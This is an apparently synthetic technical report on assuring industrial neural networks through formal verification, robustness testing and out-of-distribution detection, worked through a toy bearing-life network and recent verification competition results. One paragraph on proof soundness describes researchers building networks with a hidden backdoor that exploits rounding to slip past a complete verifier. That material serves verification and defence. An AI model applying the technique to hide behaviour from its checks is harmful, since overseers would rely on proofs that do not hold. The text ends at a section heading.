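# Formal verification, robustness evaluation and out-of-distribution detection in the assurance of industrial AI

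## Learned components in industry and three ways they fail

Industrial firms build neural networks into aircraft, trains, road vehicles, satellites and factory lines to find runways in camera images, inspect welds and estimate how long a part will last. If an error could hurt someone, the firm has to show that the network is safe enough for the job. Three methods supply much of the technical evidence. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated set. Robustness evaluation measures how much the output or the error rate changes when the inputs are degraded. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs unlike the network's training data.

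The evidence does not yet cover the most critical functions. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), of the train maker Alstom, write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it. The strictest class of rail function, which includes the interlocking that keeps trains off conflicting routes, must cause fewer than one hazard in 100 million hours. They give the usual accuracy target for AI models as 80 to 99%. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large however they are converted. A network that reads one camera image per second and gets 99% of them right still makes 36 errors an hour. Many of those errors may be harmless, but someone has to show which ones are. In aviation, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report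 of a 2021–2024 project, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such functions with confidence.

### What a learned component is

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. NASA (2024) calls it a "machine learnt component" or a "learning-enabled component". In this report it is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. In supervised learning, the kind industry mostly tries to certify, engineers collect examples that pair an input with its correct output. An optimisation program then adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on those examples are close to the correct ones. The engineers then freeze the weights, and the component becomes plain arithmetic that always gives the same output for the same input.

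Firms use learned components for two reasons. Sometimes engineers cannot write down the rule they need, such as a pixel-by-pixel specification of what a runway looks like. In other cases a conventional algorithm exists but needs too much computation. Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, replaced such an algorithm with a compact network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The difference matters for assurance because in the second case engineers can compare the network with the older algorithm.

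An invented network, small enough to check by hand, shows what the weights do. It estimates the remaining life y of a bearing, in hundreds of hours, from a vibration reading v and a temperature reading t, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

y = 10 − 3 ReLU(2v + t − 1) + ReLU(v − t)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so ReLU(0.7) = 0.7 and ReLU(−0.7) = 0. Each ReLU in the formula is one artificial neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the readings, adds a constant and cuts the result off at zero. Without the cut-off, any stack of weighted sums would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the life estimate could only be a flat plane over the two readings. Training sets nine numbers in this network, counting the constant in the second neuron, which happens to be zero.

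For an ordinary reading of v = 0.6 and t = 0.5, the weighted sums are 2 × 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.7 and 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Both are positive, so ReLU changes neither, and y = 10 − 3 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 8.0. The network estimates 800 hours of remaining life.

The training data for this network have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in each input, with a correlation of 0.9, since bearings that shake more usually run hotter too. Two requirements apply:

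- More vibration, at the same temperature, must never raise y.
- Small sensor noise must not move y by more than 0.5, which is 50 hours.

Collins Aerospace contributed three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of aircraft parts to a competition for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists their requirements, which include monotonicity (the estimate must move in the right direction when a reading shifts) and limited sensitivity to disturbed readings, as in the bearing example. The estimate must also stay within an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. The real networks take measurements from a set of sensors over a window of time, so nobody can check them by hand.

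### Why tracing code to requirements stops working

To get conventional aviation software approved, engineers document each stage of its development. They write requirements, refine them into a design and then into code, and trace each line of code back to the requirement it serves. They derive tests from the requirements and measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. A line that serves no requirement, or that no test runs, may contain unintended behaviour.

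Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain that traceability fails at the weights because nobody can read a weight and name the requirement it implements. The −3 in the bearing network is a small example. No engineer chose it, it affects the estimate for three quarters of all possible readings, and it bears on both requirements. Tracing weights to requirements is hopeless in a network with millions of them.

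Code coverage fails because a network runs essentially the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can give 100% coverage. The calculation at v = 0.6 and t = 0.5 used all nine numbers of the bearing network, but it is evidence about only one pair of readings. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, also treats code coverage as inapplicable to AI.

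The older methods still work for part of the system. The program that loads the weights and multiplies them is ordinary software, which engineers can trace and test as they always have. They also have to check that the network behaves the same on the small computer in the aircraft as on the large one that trained it. But these checks give no reason to believe that the weights themselves are right. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by experts from Airbus, Renault, the French railway SNCF and other firms, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain that data determine a learned algorithm's behaviour, as instructions determine a classical one's. They also list three sources of error, none of which is a bug in the code. The chosen type of function may be unable to match the wanted one, the examples are only a sample of the possible inputs, and the optimisation may stop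 at weights that are not the best available.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) compared existing aerospace standards with the way engineers develop machine learning and, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, found that the traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own. Much of the assurance work therefore shifts to the data, the training process and the behaviour of the finished function. The European aviation regulator, EASA, calls this shift learning assurance.

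### The operational design domain and the training distribution

If the evidence is about a component's behaviour, someone has to state which inputs it covers. The operational design domain (ODD) defines these inputs as the set of conditions, with their ranges and combinations, under which the engineers intend the component to work. For a network that looks for defects in photographs of welds, experts in the French research programme Confiance.ai set limits on the image brightness, the part's rotation (up to 30 degrees either way) and its displacement (up to 5 millimetres).

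*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer ODD for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away along its track, with no more than 10 degrees of roll to either side and the nose between level and 8 degrees down. The runway must have its distinctive markings and be fully visible, in clear daylight without fog or rain.

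People write the ODD, while the training distribution comes from the data. It is the pattern of inputs that the training examples represent, including which values occur together and how often. In the bearing example, the ODD is the square containing every vibration reading v and temperature reading t from 0 to 1, but the training data fill only a narrow band along its diagonal. At a given temperature, the vibration readings have a standard deviation of about 0.2 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.09, less than half their overall standard deviation of 0.2. A cold bearing that shakes hard, say v = 0.9 with t = 0.1, is inside the ODD, yet almost nothing in the data resembles it. A vibration reading of 1.3 is outside the ODD.

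Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, make the same distinction using traffic signs. For a sign detector in cars sold in Europe, a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD, though the network may never have learned it, while a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. Hodge and colleagues call both signs out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the data used to train and test the component. Dario and colleagues use the term only for inputs inside the ODD. This report follows the more common usage, which covers inputs both inside and outside it.

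Training data can also lie outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic runway images against the position and angle limits of their ODD and found that only 7,868, about 64%, fell inside. They discarded the rest before training.

An output can be wrong even when the component stays inside both boundaries. The runway detector made an error on about 20% of 2,212 undisturbed test images. The test was strict, counting as an error any missed or spurious runway and any predicted box whose overlap with the true box was less than 70% of the area they cover together. The ODD records where engineers intend a component to work, but in this test it was a poor guide to where the detector did work. Error rates calculated from the published figures were roughly 20% for images within the position and angle limits and 22% for images beyond them.

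It still matters for safety, because every claim about the component depends on it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) therefore concludes that the surrounding system must pass the component only inputs that are within the defined domain and consistent with the training distribution.

### Three failures and the methods aimed at them

**The network breaks a requirement on ordinary inputs.** The sensors are working and the readings are well within the ODD, but a life estimate rises when vibration rises. Ordinary testing can miss this because a test compares the output at one point with a correct value, and an estimate can be close to correct at every tested point while rising slightly between two of them. The vibration requirement is a functional property, which means it applies to the output for every input in a stated set. That set contains infinitely many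 points.

Engineers use formal verification to check for this failure before deployment, on the frozen weights. A verification tool treats the network as a mathematical formula and tries either to prove that no input in the set breaks the property or to find one that does. Engineers can verify only properties they can state mathematically. "More vibration never means a longer life" is easy to state over the two readings, but "the box surrounds the runway" has no definition in terms of pixels. Firms often choose a learned component because they lack such a definition.

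**The output moves too much under a small disturbance, or the network performs badly in poor conditions.** A perturbation is a defined change to an input, such as sensor noise, blur or a missing reading. When Dario and colleagues added random noise to the runway images at three strengths, the share of images with an error rose from 20% to 32%, 60% and 82%. Blur from a badly focused lens raised it to 25%, 42% and 62%. Artificial fog did much less harm, with 29% at its thickest, although fog is the condition that the written ODD excludes. The conditions that are hard for a person are evidently not a safe guide to those that are hard for a network. An attacker can also design a perturbation to cause an error, sometimes one too slight for a person to notice.

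Robustness evaluation tests for this failure, and it too is done mainly before deployment. Engineers perturb known inputs and measure how the output changes. Robustness is how well the component keeps its performance under perturbations and adverse conditions. It includes a narrower property called local stability, which means that the output stays within a stated tolerance for all small perturbations of one given input. To meet its noise requirement, the bearing network must be locally stable around every reading the firm intends to rely on. Robustness evaluation and formal verification overlap here, because a stability requirement is precise enough to check by proof as well as by measurement. A requirement about fog is usually not precise enough for a proof unless someone first supplies a mathematical model of fog.

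**The network gives a normal-looking output for an input it was never built for.** A function returns a value for whatever numbers go in. The bearing formula produces a number of hours even when the sensor is loose, and a classifier with only European signs on its list labels a Chinese sign as one of those. Proofs and robustness tests give little protection, since they cover inputs that engineers thought of in advance.

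Out-of-distribution detection is one kind of run-time monitor, a check that raises an alarm when an input, an internal signal or an output looks unsafe to rely on. The system then needs a fallback, such as a conventional algorithm or a handover to a person. Engineers have to choose the alarm threshold and test the monitor before deployment. Hodge and colleagues place testing and formal checks at that stage, and monitoring throughout the system's time in service.

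The failures overlap more than the methods do. In the laboratory, a badly blurred runway image counts as a perturbed input because engineers know the clean original. In flight there is no original to compare it with, so the same image reaches the monitor as a possible OOD input. A systematic review of certification approaches, cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal verification, run-time monitoring and limits built into the system's architecture each met only some of the certification objectives.

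## How formal verification proves a property of a neural network

A verification task consists of a frozen network f, a set X of inputs and a condition Q on the output. The claim to prove is:

for all x in X, f(x) satisfies Q

At v = 0.6 and t = 0.4, the bearing network gives y = 10 − 3 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 8.4. If noise can shift each reading by up to 0.05, X is the square with v from 0.55 to 0.65 and t from 0.35 to 0.45. Q is the noise requirement that y stay within 0.5 of 8.4, which means between 7.9 and 8.9.

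Verification tools search for an exception, an input in X whose output breaks Q. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, describe three ways the search can end:

- **Proof.** The tool shows that no exception can exist.
- **Counterexample.** The tool returns a concrete input that breaks Q. If the noise could reach 0.06, for example, v = 0.54 and t = 0.34 would be a counterexample, because y rises there to 8.94.
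- **Undecided.** The method is too coarse to settle the matter, or the time runs out.

An undecided result is no evidence of a fault, and no evidence of safety either.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Unsoundness is the more serious flaw because it can put a false claim into a safety argument, whereas incompleteness may waste some of an engineer's effort.

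### Why ReLU networks are hard to verify

Without ReLU units, verification would be easy, because a flat plane over X has its highest and lowest values at the corners. Each unit folds that plane, since it can be active (its weighted sum passes through) or inactive (its output is zero). Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear formula again. The bearing network has two units and therefore four formulas:

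| First unit | Second unit | Life estimate |
|---|---|---|
| active | active | y = 13 − 5v − 4t |
| active | inactive | y = 13 − 6v − 3t |
| inactive | active | y = 10 + v − t |
| inactive | inactive | y = 10 |

Every additional unit can double the number of formulas. Each network in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that researchers often use as a test case, has 300 units and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Most of these cannot occur for any real input, but a tool still has to rule them out. In *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, Khedher, Awadid and colleagues describe ExactReach, a tool that computes the exact set of possible outputs piece by piece. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the size of the network.

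Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause in a list hold, where each clause has a form like "a or b or not c". No known method is fast on all 3-SAT problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

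A network that encodes a puzzle has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the clause above, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. To detect fractional values, a pair of units for each variable computes ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The property "no input makes all these results zero" is then true exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle. Verification is also no harder than other NP-complete problems, because a computer can quickly check whether a given state for every unit allows a counterexample.

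NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a particular network may still be practical to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* included 100 such puzzles, each with up to 100 variables and written as a ReLU network, and four tools solved all of them.

### Interval bounds and linear bounds

The method that needs the least computation passes ranges of values through the network. Over the noise square, the first unit's sum 2v + t − 1 lies between 0.45 and 0.75, and the second unit's sum v − t lies between 0.10 and 0.30. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU does not change them. The lower bound on y is then 10 − 3 × 0.75 + 0.10 = 7.85, and the upper bound is 10 − 3 × 0.45 + 0.30 = 8.95. These interval bounds allow a change of up to 0.55, which exceeds the limit of 0.5, so this method cannot decide whether the property holds.

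The bounds are correct but too wide. The output y would fall to 7.85 only if the first unit's sum were at its largest, which occurs at v = 0.65, and the second's were at its smallest, which occurs at v = 0.55. One reading cannot have both values. Interval arithmetic does not track the dependence between units that share an input, and the resulting excess width builds up from layer to layer. Khedher and colleagues report the same weakness in MaxSens, an interval-based tool.

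Linear bound propagation keeps the connection by bounding each unit with a formula in the inputs instead of a pair of numbers. Both units stay active throughout the square, so the formula y = 13 − 5v − 4t is exact here. Noise of up to 0.05 on each reading can change y by at most 5 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.45. That is below 0.5, so the bearing network is locally stable at this reading for every noisy version in the square.

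Things get harder when a unit can change state within the set. Take the reading v = t = 0.5, where y = 8.5, and widen the noise slightly to 0.055. The first unit stays active, but the second unit's sum now runs from −0.11 to 0.11. No single line matches ReLU over that range, so the method traps it between two lines. If the sum z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, then:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

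With l = −0.11 and u = 0.11, the upper line is 0.5z + 0.055. Substituting it into the network's formula gives y ≤ 13.055 − 5.5v − 3.5t. The right-hand side is largest at v = t = 0.445, where it equals 9.05. The bound on the change is therefore 0.55, and this case is undecided. The interval bound would have been 0.605.

In a deep network, the CROWN method starts at the output and replaces each unit by one of its lines, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes α to make the final bound as tight as possible. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can loosen the bound but not make it invalid.

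PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, preserve the connection between units differently. They use zonotopes, which express every quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared noise terms. On the original noise square this gives y = 8.4 − 0.25e₁ − 0.20e₂, with e₁ and e₂ between −1 and 1, so y again changes by at most 0.45. Khedher and colleagues place such methods under abstract interpretation, a technique first developed for ordinary programs. It replaces the exact set of outputs with a larger set that is easier to compute, and if the larger set is safe, so is the exact one.

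### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a tool can split the problem and bound each part separately. At v = t = 0.5, the obvious split is on the state of the second unit:

- If v ≥ t, the unit is active and y = 13 − 5v − 4t.
- If v ≤ t, the unit is inactive and y = 13 − 6v − 3t.

In both formulas the coefficients of v and t add up to 9, so noise of 0.055 changes y by at most 9 × 0.055 = 0.495. Because the two cases cover every reading, this proves the property that linear bounds left undecided.

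In a larger network, the tool drops each case it has proved and splits another unit in each remaining case. If necessary, it continues until no unit is left to split. Every case is then linear, and a linear program (an optimisation problem with only linear formulas) settles it exactly. This makes the method complete for ReLU networks, but the number of cases can double with every split, so much of the work in these tools goes into choosing which unit to split next. The β-CROWN part of α,β-CROWN uses conditions such as v ≥ t when calculating the bounds, which tightens the bounds further.

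A tool can also split the input ranges. On the original noise square, cutting the vibration range at 0.6 and applying plain interval bounds to each half lowers the bound on the change from 0.55 to exactly 0.5, which just meets the requirement. Input splitting suits problems with few inputs. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, cutting every range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and units on larger ones.

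### Exact encodings

Instead of writing a special algorithm, engineers can translate the network into constraints for a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Khedher and colleagues describe the "big-M" encoding, which gives each ReLU unit a switch θ that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. With z for the weighted sum and a for the unit's output, the usual constraints are:

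a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ Mθ, a ≤ z + M(1 − θ), θ = 0 or 1

M is a constant at least as large as the largest absolute value z can take. Setting θ = 1 forces a = z, and θ = 0 forces a = 0, so the constraints reproduce ReLU exactly. The solver then searches for the largest change in y that the constraints allow.

The choice of M matters a great deal in practice because solvers first let θ take fractional values and branch on the switches only when that is not enough. For the second unit at v = t = 0.5, M = 0.11 is large enough, and fractional switches give a ≤ 0.5z + 0.055, the same upper line as before. With M = 10 they give a ≤ 0.5z + 5, which is too loose to be useful. The tool MIPVerify therefore computes bounds for every unit first. It can also find the smallest disturbance that breaks a property. At v = 0.6 and t = 0.4, that disturbance is 0.5 / 9, or about 0.056, on each reading.

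Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical reasoning with arithmetic. Dolcetti and colleagues explain that the solver receives the network together with the negation of the property. If it finds values that satisfy both, they are a counterexample, and if it shows that no such values exist, the property holds. When a combination of unit states leads to a contradiction, a modern solver records it and skips every later case that contains it. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines this technique with the bounding methods described above.

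The table gives each method's bound on the change in y, for a limit of 0.5. "Sound" and "complete" apply to ReLU networks with exact arithmetic.

| Method | v = 0.6, t = 0.4, noise 0.05 | v = t = 0.5, noise 0.055 | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.55, undecided | 0.605, undecided | yes | no |
| Linear bounds | 0.45, proved | 0.55, undecided | yes | no |
| Linear bounds with branching | 0.45, proved | 0.495, proved | yes | yes |
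| Exact encoding | 0.45, proved | 0.495, proved | yes | yes |

### What the tools can handle

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for these tools, provides the best public evidence of what they can do. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and most teams choose one with a single graphics processor. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it solved 2,575 of the 2,699 questions in the main track (95%), according to the tables in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373 (94%). The 2026 track had 24 sets of questions instead of 16, and several of the added sets were hard, so the small drop does not mean that the tool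 got worse.

These totals flatter the tools somewhat. Almost a third of the 2026 questions concerned small networks that screen sentences, with about 4,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. On the rest it solved 91%. The results for selected sets in 2026 vary widely:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Time per question | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
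| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| Collins Aerospace, remaining useful life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | about 6 min | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 8 min | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s | 80% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | about 20 min | 100% |

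The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGG-16, the largest network, but there were only 18 and some allowed just one pixel to change. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but they multiply internal signals by one another, so fixing the ReLU states does not make them linear. The transformer set also excluded every problem that plain linear bounds could solve, so the 61.5% score reflects hard cases and does not predict performance on a typical image. For the traffic signs, all 36 answers were counterexamples, and no tool proved any property.

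The size of the input set matters at least as much. For control systems with two to six inputs, tools proved or refuted properties over the whole range of states. For images, they usually cover only a tiny neighbourhood of one picture. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 problems about indoor robots, but these involved camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A firm can realistically hope for a guarantee over its whole operational design domain if it uses a small network that reads a few sensors. For a network that processes camera images, it will get proofs around individual images and has to argue separately about the images in between.

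Much of the tools' success comes from branching. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries a quick attack and then linear bounds without branching, solved 46% of the 2026 questions. More time helps but does not settle every question. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 stability questions concerning six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. About 5% of the questions remained undecided.

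The largest gap between two of his networks came on a task where widening the network raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4% but lowered the share of images that were both correctly classified and provably stable from 66% to 60%. The undecided share rose from 7% to 14%, so the wider network may be no less stable, only harder to verify, but an engineer who needs the proof would still choose the narrower one.

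Dolcetti and colleagues point out that a firm needs to repeat a proof only when the network or the property changes. This makes long run times less of an obstacle for a finished product. The tools are also becoming easier to access. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, an example for its R2026a release, runs the winning tool from within the company's commercial software. Large language models are still far too large for these tools. According to Dolcetti and colleagues, they have up to hundreds of billions of parameters, while most competition networks have at most a few million.

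### What can undermine a proof

The calculations above use exact numbers, but computers round their results. The interval bounds on the two halves of the noise square came out at exactly 0.5, so a rounding error in the last digit could have put the computed bound on either side of the limit. A tool can stay sound by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that errors can only widen the interval. PyRAT's developers say that it is sound in this sense on an ordinary processor, but they do not claim this for graphics processors, which the fastest tools use for most of their computation.

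Rounding can affect more than borderline cases. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ gives 0, because 10¹⁷ + 1 is rounded to 10¹⁷, while (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce very different results. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues used such effects to build networks with a hidden backdoor that MIPVerify missed, although its method is complete in theory. Tiny random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but the researchers expected others to be possible. Because the networks were built maliciously, the result is a stronger warning about models from an untrusted supplier than about a firm's own.

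Problems also arise with networks that were not built to mislead a verifier. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 the organisers of VNN-COMP found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026 the organisers fixed one software version as the reference. A counterexample that violates the property on that version with no tolerance counts as a refutation. If it is valid only with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output, the tool that found it still earns points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. The organisers call this a compromise and acknowledge that the answer in borderline cases depends on the implementation. An engineer can avoid most of the problem by requiring a margin. For example, the bearing proof at 0.45 is much safer against rounding than one at 0.4999999.

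Verifiers are also large programs, and they have bugs. The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench to expose these bugs, using questions with planted counterexamples that the usual search methods have difficulty finding. Every property in the 2025 version was false, but NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA 18. Both tools earned points for them under the strict scoring that decided the ranking, and only a second scoring, with a tolerance of one millionth, counted all 30 as wrong. In the main track of 2026, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while CORA and α,β-CROWN gave one each. PyRAT gave none, and neither did the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers had created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

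Some benchmarks offer little chance of detecting a false proof. In 2026, ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions in one set, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The designers had removed nearly all questions with known counterexamples from that set, so there was little to contradict a wrong claim. ACT may have found a better method, but it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere.

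How much a "proved" result guarantees also depends on the method used. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches near the extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer states that such results are unsound. In 2025, the scoring with tolerance counted 403 of its answers on the sentence-screening networks as wrong. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, includes exact methods and a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A safety argument therefore has to include the method and its settings as well as the name of the tool.

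Engineers can check a verifier by running a second tool with a different design, or by running the network on many inputs from X and seeing whether each output falls within the computed bounds. A single output outside the bounds reveals a bug, and ACT includes such a test. Neither check gives certainty, but a proof certificate comes much closer. The verifier records each step of its proof, and a small separate program checks them all. For the bearing network at v = t = 0.5, the certificate could consist of the split into v ≥ t and v ≤ t, the linear formula for each case and the two sums that give 0.495. Anyone can check these in exact fractions without trusting the program that found them. Isac, Barrett and colleagues built certificates into the verifier Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, but its 2025 and 2026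 reports list the requirement as a longer-term goal.

A proof applies only to the network that was analysed, and the network in the product may differ. Engineers often store weights and signals with fewer digits to fit a small on-board computer. Suppose this shifts the bearing network's output by at most ε anywhere in the noise square. The shift can affect both the original estimate and the disturbed one, so the proved limit on the change becomes 0.45 + 2ε, and the requirement still holds if ε is at most 0.025. Storing the two unit outputs in steps of 1/256 moves y by less than 0.008, so the requirement still holds. Steps of 1/16 could move y by 0.125, which is above the limit for ε, so engineers would have to verify the rounded network itself.

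Several of the competition's networks were simplified to make them easier to verify. The transformer set uses shallower and narrower models than the originals and swaps one type of layer for another. The object-detection set replaces the main part of the original network with a much smaller one. The database set uses a single large network trained to stand in for a tree of smaller ones, because the tools could not handle the switch between them. Such changes are reasonable in a benchmark, but a firm has to verify the network that it ships, or bound the difference between that network and the simplified one, as in the bearing example.

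## Functional properties verified on industrial networks

The noise requirement on the bearing network limits how far the output may move, and it would have the same form for a network that estimated fuel flow. Engineers usually also know something about what the correct output should be. For example, more vibration should never lead to a longer predicted remaining life, and a drone should turn away from an aircraft that is about to hit it. Verification tools can also check these functional properties once someone has written them as formulas.

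### Where the properties come from

Some properties come from physics. A bearing does not repair itself, so worse readings cannot mean a longer life. Others come from a reference, such as the lookup table or slow simulation that a network replaces. The rest come from safety requirements. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025), a review from the particle physics laboratory, gives the example of a temperature that must never exceed 60°C. A safety engineer derives such a requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into concrete limits, and an expert in formal methods encodes it for a tool. The three use different technical languages and often misunderstand one another, so the process usually takes several rounds.

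Most functional properties take one of these forms, for all inputs x in a set X:

| Kind | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output bounds | a ≤ f(x) ≤ b | A generator's power stays within its limits |
| Monotonicity | f(x′) ≤ f(x) if x′ differs from x only by a higher value of a chosen input | More vibration never means a longer life |
| Agreement with a reference g | −ε ≤ f(x) − g(x) ≤ ε | The network stays close to the table it replaces |

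Output bounds are the simplest functional properties. Over its whole operational design domain (ODD), the bearing network's estimate lies between 4 (at v = t = 1) and 10.5 (at v = 0.5 and t = 0), so it satisfies a requirement to stay between 0 and 11. But the lower bound is a serious defect, because a network that never predicts less than 400 hours cannot warn that a bearing is about to fail.

CERN engineers checked for this kind of gap in a network that controls a cooling tower. They wanted to know whether any input produces a fan speed in a given range. Verifiers prove claims about all inputs, so the engineers gave the tool the opposite claim, that every output lies outside the range. They hoped for a counterexample, because a proof would mean that no input produces a fan speed in that range.

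Agreement with a reference is the most demanding functional property to verify. Suppose an older table lists bearing lives at readings 0.02 apart. Every possible reading is within 0.01 of a table entry in both v and t, and the network's output can change by at most 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 over that distance. Comparing the network with the table at all 51 × 51 = 2,601 entries therefore covers the whole ODD, if the engineer allows for this 0.09 and for the reference's own change between entries. With five inputs the table would need 345 million entries, and with 400 inputs the approach is infeasible. Collins Aerospace is working on this problem for avionics. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a way to prove a bound on a network's error on unseen inputs, whereas the usual statistical bounds hold only with a stated level of confidence.

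### A stable network that breaks monotonicity

The bearing network fails its vibration requirement. When 2v + t is below 1 and v is above t, only the second ReLU unit is active and y = 10 + v − t, so more vibration raises the predicted life. With t = 0, predicted life rises from 10.2 to 10.4 as v increases from 0.2 to 0.4, and peaks at 10.5 when v = 0.5.

A stability test does not reveal this. At v = 0.3 and t = 0.1, noise of 0.06 on each reading moves the output by at most 0.12, far below the limit of 0.5. At v = 0.6 and t = 0.4, the same noise violates the stability requirement, even though the estimate correctly falls as vibration rises. Engineers therefore have to check both stability, which limits the size of a change in the output, and monotonicity, which constrains its direction.

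Accuracy tests would probably miss the fault as well. The readings where the estimate rises form a triangle that covers one twelfth of the ODD. If the training data follow a normal distribution, about 9% of them fall inside this triangle, so these are ordinary readings. But the false gain never exceeds 50 hours, which is easy to overlook in an estimate of about 1,000 hours.

To check monotonicity over the whole ODD, a tool has to prove that f(v′, t) − f(v, t) is at most zero for every pair of readings (v, t) and (v′, t) with v′ ≥ v. Engineers can join two copies of the network into a larger one that outputs this difference. Until 2026 they had to do this for VNN-COMP, because a property in its file format could refer to only one application of one network. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the new version of the format lets them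 state the comparison between the two outputs directly.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking the monotonicity of an arbitrary network has the same worst-case complexity as certifying its robustness, so the same solvers apply. The paper also covers networks that use smooth sigmoid units instead of ReLU, for which the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial conditions holds for all real numbers. Existing monotonicity checkers therefore either handle only piecewise linear networks or are incomplete.

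An engineer can also make the check unnecessary by building the property into the network. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) explains that a network's output never falls as its inputs rise if all its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease. Feeding such a network −v and −t would give an estimate that never rises as the readings rise. This rule would exclude the faulty term ReLU(v − t), but it would also exclude −3 ReLU(2v + t − 1), which behaves correctly because the negative weights before and after the ReLU cancel out. The restriction may make the network fit the data less well.

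### Collision avoidance

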